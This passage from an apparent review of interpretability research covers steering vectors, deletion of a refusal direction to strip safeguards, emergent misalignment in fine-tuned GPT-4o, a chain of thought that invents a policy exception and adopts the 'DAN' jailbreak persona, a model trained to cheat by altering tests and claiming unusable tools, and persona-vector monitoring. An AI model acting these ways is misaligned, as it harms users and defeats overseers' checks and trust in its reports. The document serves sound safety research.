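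Zou and colleagues also compared ways of finding a direction, using judgements of which situation would make someone happier. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, found the direction that classified the situations best, but adding or subtracting that direction hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference of means did best overall across tests of classifying, steering and removal, which is a practical reason to prefer it over a classifier when the aim is to change behaviour as well as detect it.

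When used to measure a behaviour, the vectors also responded to other things. In Panickssery and colleagues' tests, activations pointed along the refusal vector at phrases like "I cannot help" and against it at a phrase about hacking a friend's Instagram account, even though both phrases came from the same refusal. Zou and colleagues' lie detector gave high readings when a model lied about an exam grade, but also when the model wrote that it would report the true grade and then added that lying might be tempting. Their immorality detector responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. A monitor with this fault would raise false alarms whenever a conversation turned to lying or violence.

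### Deleting a direction

If a model needs a direction in order to produce a behaviour, deleting the direction should stop the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for refusal. For each of several chat models they computed one difference of means, r, and removed whatever part of each activation lay along it:

$$h' = h-\frac{h\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\,r$$

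In the earlier two-dimensional example, removing the direction (3, 4) from the activation (4, 3) leaves (1.12, −0.84), whose projection on the direction is zero. This operation removes the entire component along the direction for every input, whereas subtracting a fixed vector would leave an amount that varies with the input. Arditi and colleagues applied the operation at every layer and every token.

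The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench test set. After the researchers deleted the direction, the models refused far fewer and wrote unsafe answers. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues therefore called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Later work accepts the experiment but disputes that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two challenges from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, any of which could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for judging that a request is harmful and for refusing it, so a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) can suppress the refusal while the activations still indicate harm. Zou and colleagues had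 seen signs of this in 2023. Adding a nonsensical string to a harmful request usually made the chat model Vicuna-13B comply, but a harmfulness direction still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones more than 90% of the time.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unsafe, unclear, or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and related kinds had more similar directions. Yet steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing when the model should and refusing when it shouldn't. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this is because the kinds share a core set of features that produce refusal, while each adds others that affect the wording.

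Counting directions is therefore a poor way to count traits. Two vectors can have low cosine similarity and still affect behaviour in nearly the same way. Deleting one direction may also leave others that support the same behaviour, as the 2026 study found for refusal.

### Amplifying features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The work described so far used models whose weights anyone can download. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was then selling. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and were trained on activations from the residual stream halfway through the network. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest autoencoder,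 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Templeton and colleagues steered with a feature by clamping it, which meant holding it at a fixed value while the model ran. One feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When they clamped this feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When they clamped it to three times its highest normal value, Claude reported an error in a correct program. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value, Claude predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without the bug.

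The features for character traits are more relevant to persona vectors. Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, quotes three that the researchers related to sycophancy, for sympathetic agreement, sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise. The dictionary thus divided sycophancy, which Panickssery and colleagues had treated as one behaviour, into several features. According to the forum post *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, amplifying sycophancy led to wildly excessive praise of the user. The post also lists a feature for secrecy, and Marks and colleagues later cited such features as able to make the Assistant secretive.

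Templeton and colleagues reported that manipulating the features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias changed Claude's output. They also warned against inferring too much from the existence of such features, since a model can know about lies without telling them. For example, a model needs some representation of secrecy to follow a spy novel.

### Strength, layer and side effects

The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer and strength chosen. The wedding vector affected GPT-2-XL most at layer 6, while Panickssery and colleagues' vectors worked best in Llama 2 7B around layer 13. A vector taken from layer 13 of that model also worked when added at earlier layers, but lost most of its effect when added from about layer 17 onwards. Panickssery and colleagues suggested that by then the network has already used the relevant information, so changing it makes little difference.

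Adding a vector too strongly makes the text worse. At a strength of 100, the wedding vector made GPT-2-XL repeat broken phrases about a wedding. Panickssery and colleagues used only small multiples of their vectors because larger ones reduced the quality of the writing, according to both GPT-4 and human readers. They suspected that adding the vector at every token was part of the problem, and proposed steering fewer tokens.

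Even moderate steering made text less fluent. Turner and colleagues later extended their tests to newer models and measured disfluency by how improbable the text was according to another language model, so higher scores are worse. With the love-minus-hate vector, LLaMA-3 8B turned negative film reviews positive 67% of the time instead of 42%, but its disfluency rose from 6.1 to 15.2. Steering from positive to negative raised the success rate from 14% to only 27%. The same vector made the model OPT about a sixth less toxic, but raised its disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

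It is less clear whether steering makes models lose knowledge. The wedding vector had almost no effect on GPT-2-XL's answers to a test of general knowledge, though Turner and colleagues did not examine reasoning. Panickssery and colleagues used 570 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and cut each question down to two options. The 13B model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Panickssery and colleagues judged that the vectors did no significant harm.

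That judgement seems too generous. With two options, guessing scores 0.5, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The largest falls came from subtracting the hallucination and sycophancy vectors, which is what a developer would want to do. Some of the difference may be noise in a test of this size, but a developer could not assume that removing a bad trait this way has no side effects.

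Adding a vector can also change behaviour with no obvious connection to what the vector represents. Zou and colleagues gave the 13B Llama 2 Chat model 500 harmful instructions, and it complied with none of them. It complied with all of them when they added a vector for happiness, but still with none when they added one for sadness.

The one-character account of the Assistant depends on links like this one between happiness and compliance, and a happier assistant would plausibly be less willing to refuse. The result surprised Zou and colleagues, though, and it may have a simpler cause. In their example, the steered model began its reply with excitement about helping, and text that begins that way rarely continues with a refusal. A test would start the reply with a neutral opening and check whether the model still complied.

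One remedy for side effects is to make steering depend on the input. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-13B refuse more harmful requests. Adding a harmfulness vector to everything raised refusals under an automated attack from 16% to 81%, but in ordinary use the share of harmless requests that the model followed fell from 94% to 86%. They then added the vector only in the direction each activation already leaned:

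$$h' = h+\operatorname{sign}(h\cdot v)\,v$$

This amplifies the model's existing assessment of whether a request is harmful, rather than pushing it to treat every request as harmful. Refusals under attack rose slightly further, to 83%, and the model followed 88% of harmless requests in ordinary use. The improvement was small, and the model still refused more harmless requests than it had without steering.

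### Behaviours, concepts and pretended people

Panickssery and colleagues write about behaviours, and Arditi and colleagues write about a model's ability to refuse. Templeton and colleagues write mostly about concepts, although they say that features can change the model's demeanour, preferences and stated goals. None of the three groups needed the idea of a simulated character to build or explain a vector.

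Turner and colleagues came a little closer to it. They imagined a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Nobody in its training data is both eloquent and mathematical, so perhaps no prompt would make it write eloquent mathematics, but vectors might activate both abilities at once. This is much like Andreas's picture of a model that has learned a population of authors. Turner and colleagues also thanked janus for comments on an earlier draft. However, they speculated that a vector changes the model's active "mixture of goals and priorities", which assigns the goals to the model, whereas janus would have assigned them to a character.

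Zou and colleagues came closest to the idea of a persona in the prompts they used to find what they called "functions". They asked a model to act out two contrasting kinds of people and compared its activations. For honesty, they told it to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, and for power-seeking, an ambitious or a docile one. For a set of text adventures that score ethical conduct, they trained small additions to the weights using prompts about playing a power-seeking and immoral character. This raised the 7B model's immorality score from 100.2 to 110.0, while training in the opposite direction lowered it to 93.5.

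## June 2025: OpenAI's persona features and emergent misalignment

Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code but also became malicious on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes models trained this way as praising dictators and recommending crimes. In Betley and colleagues' tests, the effect appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions they had selected and in 6% of answers to a wider set of 48 fixed in advance.

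Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Fine-tuning on insecure code mostly did not have it either when the user asked for the code as material for a security course. The insecure code was nearly identical with and without this stated purpose, so the difference probably came from what the request implied about the assistant's intentions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they concluded that the training strengthened representations of malicious and sarcastic characters that the model had learned from its pre-training text. Their paper connects the steering methods of 2023 and 2024 to the idea of a simulated character more directly than earlier work had.

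### Bad advice about cars, health and law

Wang and colleagues first tested whether the effect was limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor.

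OpenAI's researchers scored the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues, few of which were related to the training data. A second model graded each answer from 1 to 5 for malice, and answers graded 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. A wish for more power did not count as misaligned unless it involved harming people. One prompt asks for ten ways to make money quickly. The original GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables. After fine-tuning on bad advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

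Training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every field tested, while training on correct answers never did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd replies, which the graders classed as incoherent.

The team repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. This model became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. That result counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that fine-tuning merely weakens a model's learned tendency to refuse.

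### The "bad boy" in the chain of thought

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate complete answers, which might carry hints of malice from the model that wrote them. Wang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. They trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded bad answers in four fields. The models again became broadly misaligned, especially the helpful-only versions. Because a score carries very little information, the team took the result as a sign that training was drawing on a representation the model already had.

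Before this training, o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its written reasoning, called a chain of thought. Afterwards it sometimes described itself as something else, such as a "bad boy" persona, an "edgy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN". DAN stands for "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak in which the user asks the chatbot to play a character without rules. Models rewarded for bad answers mentioned these other personas on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for good ones.

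In one chain of thought about making money quickly, the model first considers whether OpenAI's policy allows illegal suggestions. It then makes up an exception, concludes that it can portray ChatGPT as DAN, and lists theft, fraud and drug dealing.

These passages do not prove that the DAN character produced the forbidden answers. A chain of thought is also text that the network generates, and DAN prompts are common online, so a network that has learned to give forbidden answers might output the name DAN only because it often appears beside such answers. Wang and colleagues tested for a causal role by steering, but they did so in GPT-4o, so the evidence from chains of thought and the evidence from activations come from different models.

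### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

The method, called model diffing, is to find the features whose activity changes when a model is fine-tuned and then test which of them affect its behaviour.

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pre-training documents. The autoencoder had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active on each token. They used the base model because they suspected that the representations responsible for emergent misalignment had formed in pre-training. They then applied the same autoencoder to the chat model before and after fine-tuning.

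For each latent *i*, they averaged its activity over the 44 evaluation prompts and the models' answers, and calculated the increase:

$$\Delta_i=\bar{\varphi}_i(\text{after})-\bar{\varphi}_i(\text{before})$$

They averaged these increases over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, and ranked the latents by average increase. The number in each latent's name is its rank, so latent 10 had the tenth-largest average increase.

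The top 1,000 went through to the steering test. The team added each latent's direction to the original GPT-4o at every token, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Without this limit, a grader could mistake garbled text for malice. Ten latents remained:

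| Latent | Researchers' label | Rank when using only the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | 58 |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | 73 |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | 45 |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| 340 | "What not to do" | 795 |
| 274 | Conflict in fiction | below 1,000 |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | 573 |
| 249 | Understatement | 322 |
| 269 | Scathing review | 316 |
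| 573 | First-person narrative | below 1,000 |

The last column comes from a separate check. The 44 prompts were known to bring out the bad behaviour, and a developer looking for an unknown problem would not have such prompts. The team therefore ranked the latents again by how much their activity rose on the fine-tuning data alone. The four that mattered most were still in the top 100. But the steering test, which shows what a latent does, still needed prompts that reveal the bad behaviour.

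Adding latent 10 to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them better behaved. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the research, reports that subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information. OpenAI also calls steering a "blunt instrument", because answers steered strongly enough to become misaligned were sometimes incoherent or broke off.

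### Why latent 10 is called a "toxic persona"

Once the researchers had shown that the latent affected behaviour, they used several kinds of text to choose a name for it. Among pre-training documents, it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In one example, a 1941 transcript, a German fighter pilot jokes with a corporal about firing on mansions and a crowded market square. In another, a fan fiction villain plots to trap the hero into marriage.

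In conversations with chatbots, the latent was most active on offensive passages and jailbreaks. It was more active on persona jailbreaks, which ask the model to become a character with no scruples, than on jailbreaks that present a harmful request as historical research or as part of a novel. Its highest activation in a prompt distinguished persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

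When the team added the latent to GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. When offered a single wish, it responded with a wish for control over everyone's life. The vocabulary tokens closest to the latent's direction included "killing", "attackers" and "executions".

Wang and colleagues inferred that the latent represents a simulated character with consistent traits, rather than directly representing a single trait such as cruelty. Their best evidence is the jailbreak result, in which the latent activated more strongly on prompts that describe a character than on other prompts with harmful aims. But the texts that activated it most strongly also included a mock-heroic history of Texas and a news report about awards for sexist remarks, neither of which has a single villain. "Toxic speech, usually by a character" describes the examples better than any particular person would.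 The announcement used a different name for the same feature, the "misaligned persona" latent.

The behaviour of the misaligned models also suggests that more than one persona is involved. Steering GPT-4o with latent 10 made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with the sarcasm and satire latent made it state falsehoods. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control or invading privacy, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No single latent reproduced any model's pattern of misbehaviour.

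### Detecting the change and reversing it

Across the synthetic datasets, the increase in latent 10's activity separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. The team had picked the latent from a ranking based on nine of those misaligned models, which weakens the evidence. Among 2.1 million latents, there might also be one that separates a few dozen models by luck. But the steering results make luck unlikely, and the ranking did not use the models trained on subtly wrong advice.

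Wang and colleagues got their most practically useful result by varying the share of bad data in a dataset of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared in the behavioural test when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. Latent 10 became substantially more active when only 5% of either dataset was bad, while the behavioural score was still zero. The researchers suggested using such features as an early warning during training.

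The researchers saw something similar in a GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tasks, for example by altering the tests its code had to pass. It scored zero on the 44 prompts, yet latent 10 was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. In other tests, the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it could not use and to remove safety checks. The latent's activity rose less than in the models trained on bad advice or insecure code, which seems to fit the cheating model's milder misbehaviour.

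After a few steps of fine-tuning on human-written answers, even good ones, GPT-4o sometimes gave misaligned answers along with garbled ones, but latent 10 was not very active in these models. When the team excluded models that had become too incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned, and they concluded that the misalignment was probably a different effect. A monitor that relied on latent 10 would therefore detect the problem the latent was selected for, and perhaps some related ones, but not every harmful change caused by fine-tuning.

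Reversing emergent misalignment took little data. The team fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code. After 35 weight updates of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. (The announcement gives 30 updates, or 120 examples.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead, a subject unrelated to the original fault, reduced the misaligned share to 0.5%.

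The repair was less complete than these scores suggest. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours were still above their original level after 180 updates. In the model repaired with health advice, latent 10 was still more active than at the start, and that model was more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with secure code. The extra training had suppressed the broad misalignment faster than the tendency to write insecure code.

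### Why a narrow lesson has broad effects

Wang and colleagues explain the effect in terms of training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the answers in its training data. Pre-training teaches the network many personas, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Activating one of these makes bad advice about cars more probable, so when the model is fine-tuned on such advice, strengthening that persona lowers the loss. The persona then also affects the model's answers to other questions, such as how to make money quickly.

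To test part of this explanation, OpenAI's researchers added latent 10 to the original GPT-4o without changing its weights and measured the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by making the latent more active. This doesn't prove that training works this way, because many other changes to the weights would also reduce the loss.

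The comparison of characters used earlier for treacherous assistants shows why little data might be enough. Suppose that a malicious character starts out a million times less plausible than a helpful one, but makes each bad answer twice as likely. After *n* bad answers, the ratio between them is

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid D)}{P(\text{helpful}\mid D)}=2^{n}\times 10^{-6}$$

which passes 1 at the twentieth answer. The datasets contained 6,000. A third character, who gives terrible advice about cars and is decent about everything else, would fit the data as well as the malicious one, but such people are rare in books and on forums, so this character starts out less plausible. Fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation, but the arithmetic shows what the persona explanation assumes.

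The explanation also accounts for the security course. A helpful teacher might write insecure code for a class, so that code is poor evidence of malice. Nadaf tested this contrast in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. The first fine-tuning update on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first update on the same code with the educational framing. By the end of training, though, the models' answers did not show this difference. Between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The result of the control that best supports the persona account may therefore depend on model size.

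### Other explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning causes the effect by eroding the alignment that post-training had added. Orgad and colleagues (2026) later proposed a version of this idea in which fine-tuning releases harmful capabilities that earlier training had compressed in the weights. A simple erosion theory has trouble explaining the effect in the helpful-only GPT-4o, which had no safety training to lose. But that model had been trained as a helpful assistant, and losing that training could also matter.

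At about the same time as OpenAI, Soligo and colleagues (2025) described emergent misalignment without invoking a persona. According to Wang and colleagues, they computed a difference-of-means vector between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing its direction reduced misalignment in many different models. They used the same method to find separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment. These results are compatible with a persona, but also with a general direction for harmful answers.

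In 2026 Soligo and colleagues examined why training produces the broad change at all. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises their answer, general misalignment is a more stable solution than misalignment confined to one subject, and reaches a lower loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. None of their schedules fitted the bad data equally well while leaving the model noticeably better behaved elsewhere. They suggest that the persona framework may be "more high level and correlational than mechanistic", because a shift towards a toxic personality could simply be a shift towards harmful words that were already probable in the base model.

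That criticism is fair for the chains of thought and the latent's name, but less so for the steering experiments, which intervened on the model and changed its behaviour. Those experiments don't establish whether the thing they changed is a character. The simpler account, in which training makes harmful language more likely across the board, doesn't easily explain the educational control in GPT-4o, where nearly identical code had different effects. It more easily explains Zhang and colleagues' own data from an online chemistry forum. Models trained on the most highly rated answers also became broadly misaligned, although less so than models trained on the worst-rated ones, and it is hard to see what malicious character a popular chemistry answer would suggest.

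Nadaf's steering experiments offer stronger support for a structure that exists before fine-tuning. He gave the original Qwen model the same answers to read twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. Differences from four unrelated fields pointed in similar directions. When he removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the reckless-versus-cautious directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

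However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented the broad effect only by preventing the training from working. Nadaf also took the directions from a model already trained as an assistant, so they might not come from pre-training, and all his results concern one model.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the before-and-after comparison on four open models and again found that fine-tuning amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering an aligned model with individual features made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for the likely sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits OpenAI's account well, but Minegishi and colleagues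 (2026) found that documents laid out as instructions and responses, or phrased like a model's own writing, seemed important for turning such features into misbehaviour. Novels with villains may therefore have less influence than documents in which a villain answers questions.

Another possibility is that fine-tuning damages the network's ability to keep its characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a way to separate this from a shift of the Assistant towards a harmful character. Researchers would fine-tune the model on harmful data while also training it to preserve how its other personas answer questionnaires. If the Assistant still became harmful, the shift could happen without this damage.

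### The suppressed assistant

OpenAI's first study examined the latents that became more active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same dictionary and models to examine those that became less active. Many of the ten latents that best restored good behaviour were related to answering questions or giving sensible advice.

The latent whose activation fell the most, numbered −1, was also the most effective at reducing misalignment. Adding it back reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in every misaligned model. In chat conversations, it was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and no other latent was as active there. Texts that activated it had a tone similar to ChatGPT's usual explanatory tone. OpenAI called it the "assistant persona" feature.

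However, subtracting these helpful latents from the original GPT-4o often had little effect, whereas adding the toxic ones made it misaligned. OpenAI therefore described the toxic latents as driving misalignment and the helpful ones as protecting against it. On this evidence, the persona and erosion accounts are each partly right, because bad-advice training strengthens a harmful character and weakens the helpful one. Vetter and colleagues saw both changes in open models, where the weakened features were those for safety and the assistant's identity.

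### An easy case for an audit

Wang and colleagues were cautious about how far their results would generalise. They already knew what was wrong with the models, and a grader could recognise it from a few dozen prompts. They could also compare the models before and after a short, narrow course of fine-tuning, in which malice was likely to be one of the largest internal changes. A developer checking a new model after months of varied post-training would have none of these advantages, and the model may have changed so much that a dictionary trained on the base model no longer describes its activations well.

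OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) continued this work in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, moving from comparing whole models to attributing misaligned responses to particular latents. Wang and colleagues published their original study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, with two more authors.

The June 2025 announcement also suggested a rule of thumb for developers, which was to consider what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. If the rule works for training on bad advice, it should also work for training on good conduct. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks,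 including in fields outside the training data, and report that these improvements persisted when users tried to undermine them. The result is consistent with the rule, but it is a weaker test than insecure code was, because rewarding good conduct across realistic situations could produce good conduct in similar ones through ordinary generalisation, without a persona.

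## August 2025: how Anthropic extracts and monitors persona vectors

The method that Anthropic announced on 1 August 2025 takes a written description of a character trait and produces a direction for that trait, which a developer can then look for in any conversation. It doesn't require a model that already behaves badly, whereas OpenAI found its toxic persona latent by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning made it malicious.

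Anthropic cited some well-known failures as motivation for the work. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called "Sydney", declared love for users and threatened blackmail. More recently, xAI's chatbot Grok briefly sometimes identified as "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. Anthropic was also concerned about less dramatic changes, such as models flattering users or making up facts. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* adds the case of GPT-4o, which became excessively agreeable in April 2025 after OpenAI changed how it trained the model with human feedback. Anthropic tries to give its own models good characters, but admitted that this was "more of an art than a science".

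Participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, in which researchers work with mentors at the company, led the research. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names Runjin Chen first among them and lists collaborators at two American universities and the AI safety organisations Constellation and Truthful AI. The researchers demonstrated the method on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters, not on Claude.

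### From a description to a vector

The researcher supplies only a trait's name and description. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a later study of persona control, describes "evil" as actively seeking to harm, manipulate and cause suffering to humans out of malice and hatred. It describes sycophancy as putting the user's satisfaction first, with praise and agreement, and hallucination as making up facts to seem knowledgeable. It also includes a "loser", who lacks confidence and gives up easily, so a description can cover a kind of person as well as a single trait.

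A second language model uses the description to write prompts and questions. In the original work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote pairs of opposing system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also wrote 40 questions that could elicit the trait without mentioning it, such as one about how to treat animals. The model under study answered each question ten times under each prompt. With the evil prompt, it might say that animals should suffer and die, and with the helpful prompt, that we should treat them kindly.

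A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. The scores matter because a model may ignore its instructions, especially if its developer has trained it to refuse to be evil. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies the method to altruism, keeps a pair of answers only if the encouraged one scores at least 50 and the discouraged one scores below 50. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) also discards incoherent answers.

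The rest is the difference of means. For each remaining answer *i*, the researchers average the activations at layer ℓ over all the answer's tokens, which gives a vector a. They then average these over the set S⁺ of answers that show the trait and the set S⁻ of answers that do not, and subtract. Lambert writes this as

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i\in S^+}a_\ell^{(i)}-\frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j\in S^-}a_\ell^{(j)}$$

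Suppose again that activations have only two numbers. An answer of three tokens, with activations (5, 3), (7, 4) and (6, 5), has the average (6, 4). Six answers might look like this:

| System prompt | Judge's score for evil | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 92 | (6, 4) |
| Evil | 81 | (8, 6) |
| Evil | 3 (the model refused) | (1, 8) |
| Helpful | 0 | (2, 1) |
| Helpful | 2 | (4, 3) |
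| Helpful | 0 | (3, 2) |

Without the refusal, the evil answers average (7, 5) and the helpful ones (3, 2), so the vector is their difference, (4, 3). If we kept the refusal, the evil average would be (5, 6) and the vector would be (2, 4). The larger number in that vector is the second, which is highest when the model refuses, so adding the vector to the activations might make the model refuse more often as well as making it nastier.

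Researchers had been averaging and subtracting activations since 2023. Anthropic stressed that its method was automated, which in principle lets anyone extract a vector for any trait they can define. Automation also made much larger surveys practical, and Lu and colleagues later ran the procedure on 240 traits, including "speculative", "dramatic" and "acerbic". They generated 2,400 answers for each side of each trait and dropped traits whose two sides differed too little.

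An experiment by Moskvoretskii and colleagues makes it less likely that the vector only represents the instruction to be evil. They wanted vectors from base models, which don't reliably follow system prompts, so they replaced the prompt with a description of a character called Alex who wants to cause harm, and the questions with situations, such as Alex finding his neighbour's wallet. When they added the resulting vectors to the chat version of the same model, it showed the traits more strongly, even though the vectors came from text about Alex rather than instructions to the Assistant. The wording still matters, however. They compared several ways of eliciting a trait, and all of them gave working vectors, but each vector brought out a different aspect of the trait.

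### Steering as a check

Anthropic tested the vectors by adding them to the models' activations. This produced the unethical talk and flattery described earlier, and adding the hallucination vector made the models invent information. The researchers focused on these three traits, but also experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

The effect also depends on the strength of steering, which is better evidence than a few striking transcripts. In Lambert's account, a model steered towards evil at a strength of 0.5 gives slightly less ethical advice but is still mostly helpful. At 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it writes extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Lambert adds that nobody has established how strong the effect can get, and that some research suggests it eventually weakens with stronger steering.

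The check is not fully independent. According to Lambert, researchers choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect, so they should measure the final effect on new questions. The same judge also scores the answers used to extract the vector and those used to test it. If the judge mistook rudeness for evil, a rudeness vector would pass as an evil vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues addressed both problems in their own study. They extracted each vector with 20 questions and tested it on another 20, compared the results with random and shuffled controls, and found that GPT-4.1-mini's scores agreed closely with people's.

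The name "persona vector" can also be misleading, because each of Anthropic's vectors represents a single trait. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used "persona" for a character with several traits that go together. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that the field uses "persona" interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character", and they define it as a behavioural disposition.

The difference matters because a set of separate traits doesn't necessarily make a character. Lambert describes how Feng and colleagues extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions. The vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" had a cosine similarity of −0.843, but vectors from different dimensions were close to perpendicular, and Feng and colleagues could add them together to set several traits at once. This suggests traits that can be adjusted independently more than a character whose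 traits depend on one another. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the research on refusal showed that two nearly perpendicular vectors can still have similar effects on behaviour.

### What the "evil" vector contains

The description of evil covers malice, manipulation and cruelty, so its vector probably combines several concepts. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the vector down into more specific features, including ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. These features also activate on pre-training text that illustrates the same ideas, so the vector seems to be built partly from concepts the network learned during pre-training.

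*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) shows how such a breakdown works. It comes from another Fellows project on the same two models. The researchers dropped the project when they learned of OpenAI's similar study. They had fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's, and calculated the cosine similarity between this difference and each of 131,072 autoencoder features. The features with the highest similarity were those that fine-tuning had strengthened most.

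In Llama, one of these features responded to abusive relationships and manipulation. When the researchers added it to the original model and asked what it would do as ruler of the world, its answer described making disobedient people feel bad and cutting them off from their friends. Another feature responded to jailbreaks that ask for an evil version of DAN, and adding it produced a wish for a nuclear meltdown. A developer would probably want to distinguish between these quite different kinds of evil.

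Deleting ten such features from a single layer made misaligned answers considerably less common but did not eliminate them. To the researchers' surprise, the same features also became stronger, though by less, in models trained on good medical advice. An increase in a feature with an alarming name is therefore not enough to show that training did harm.

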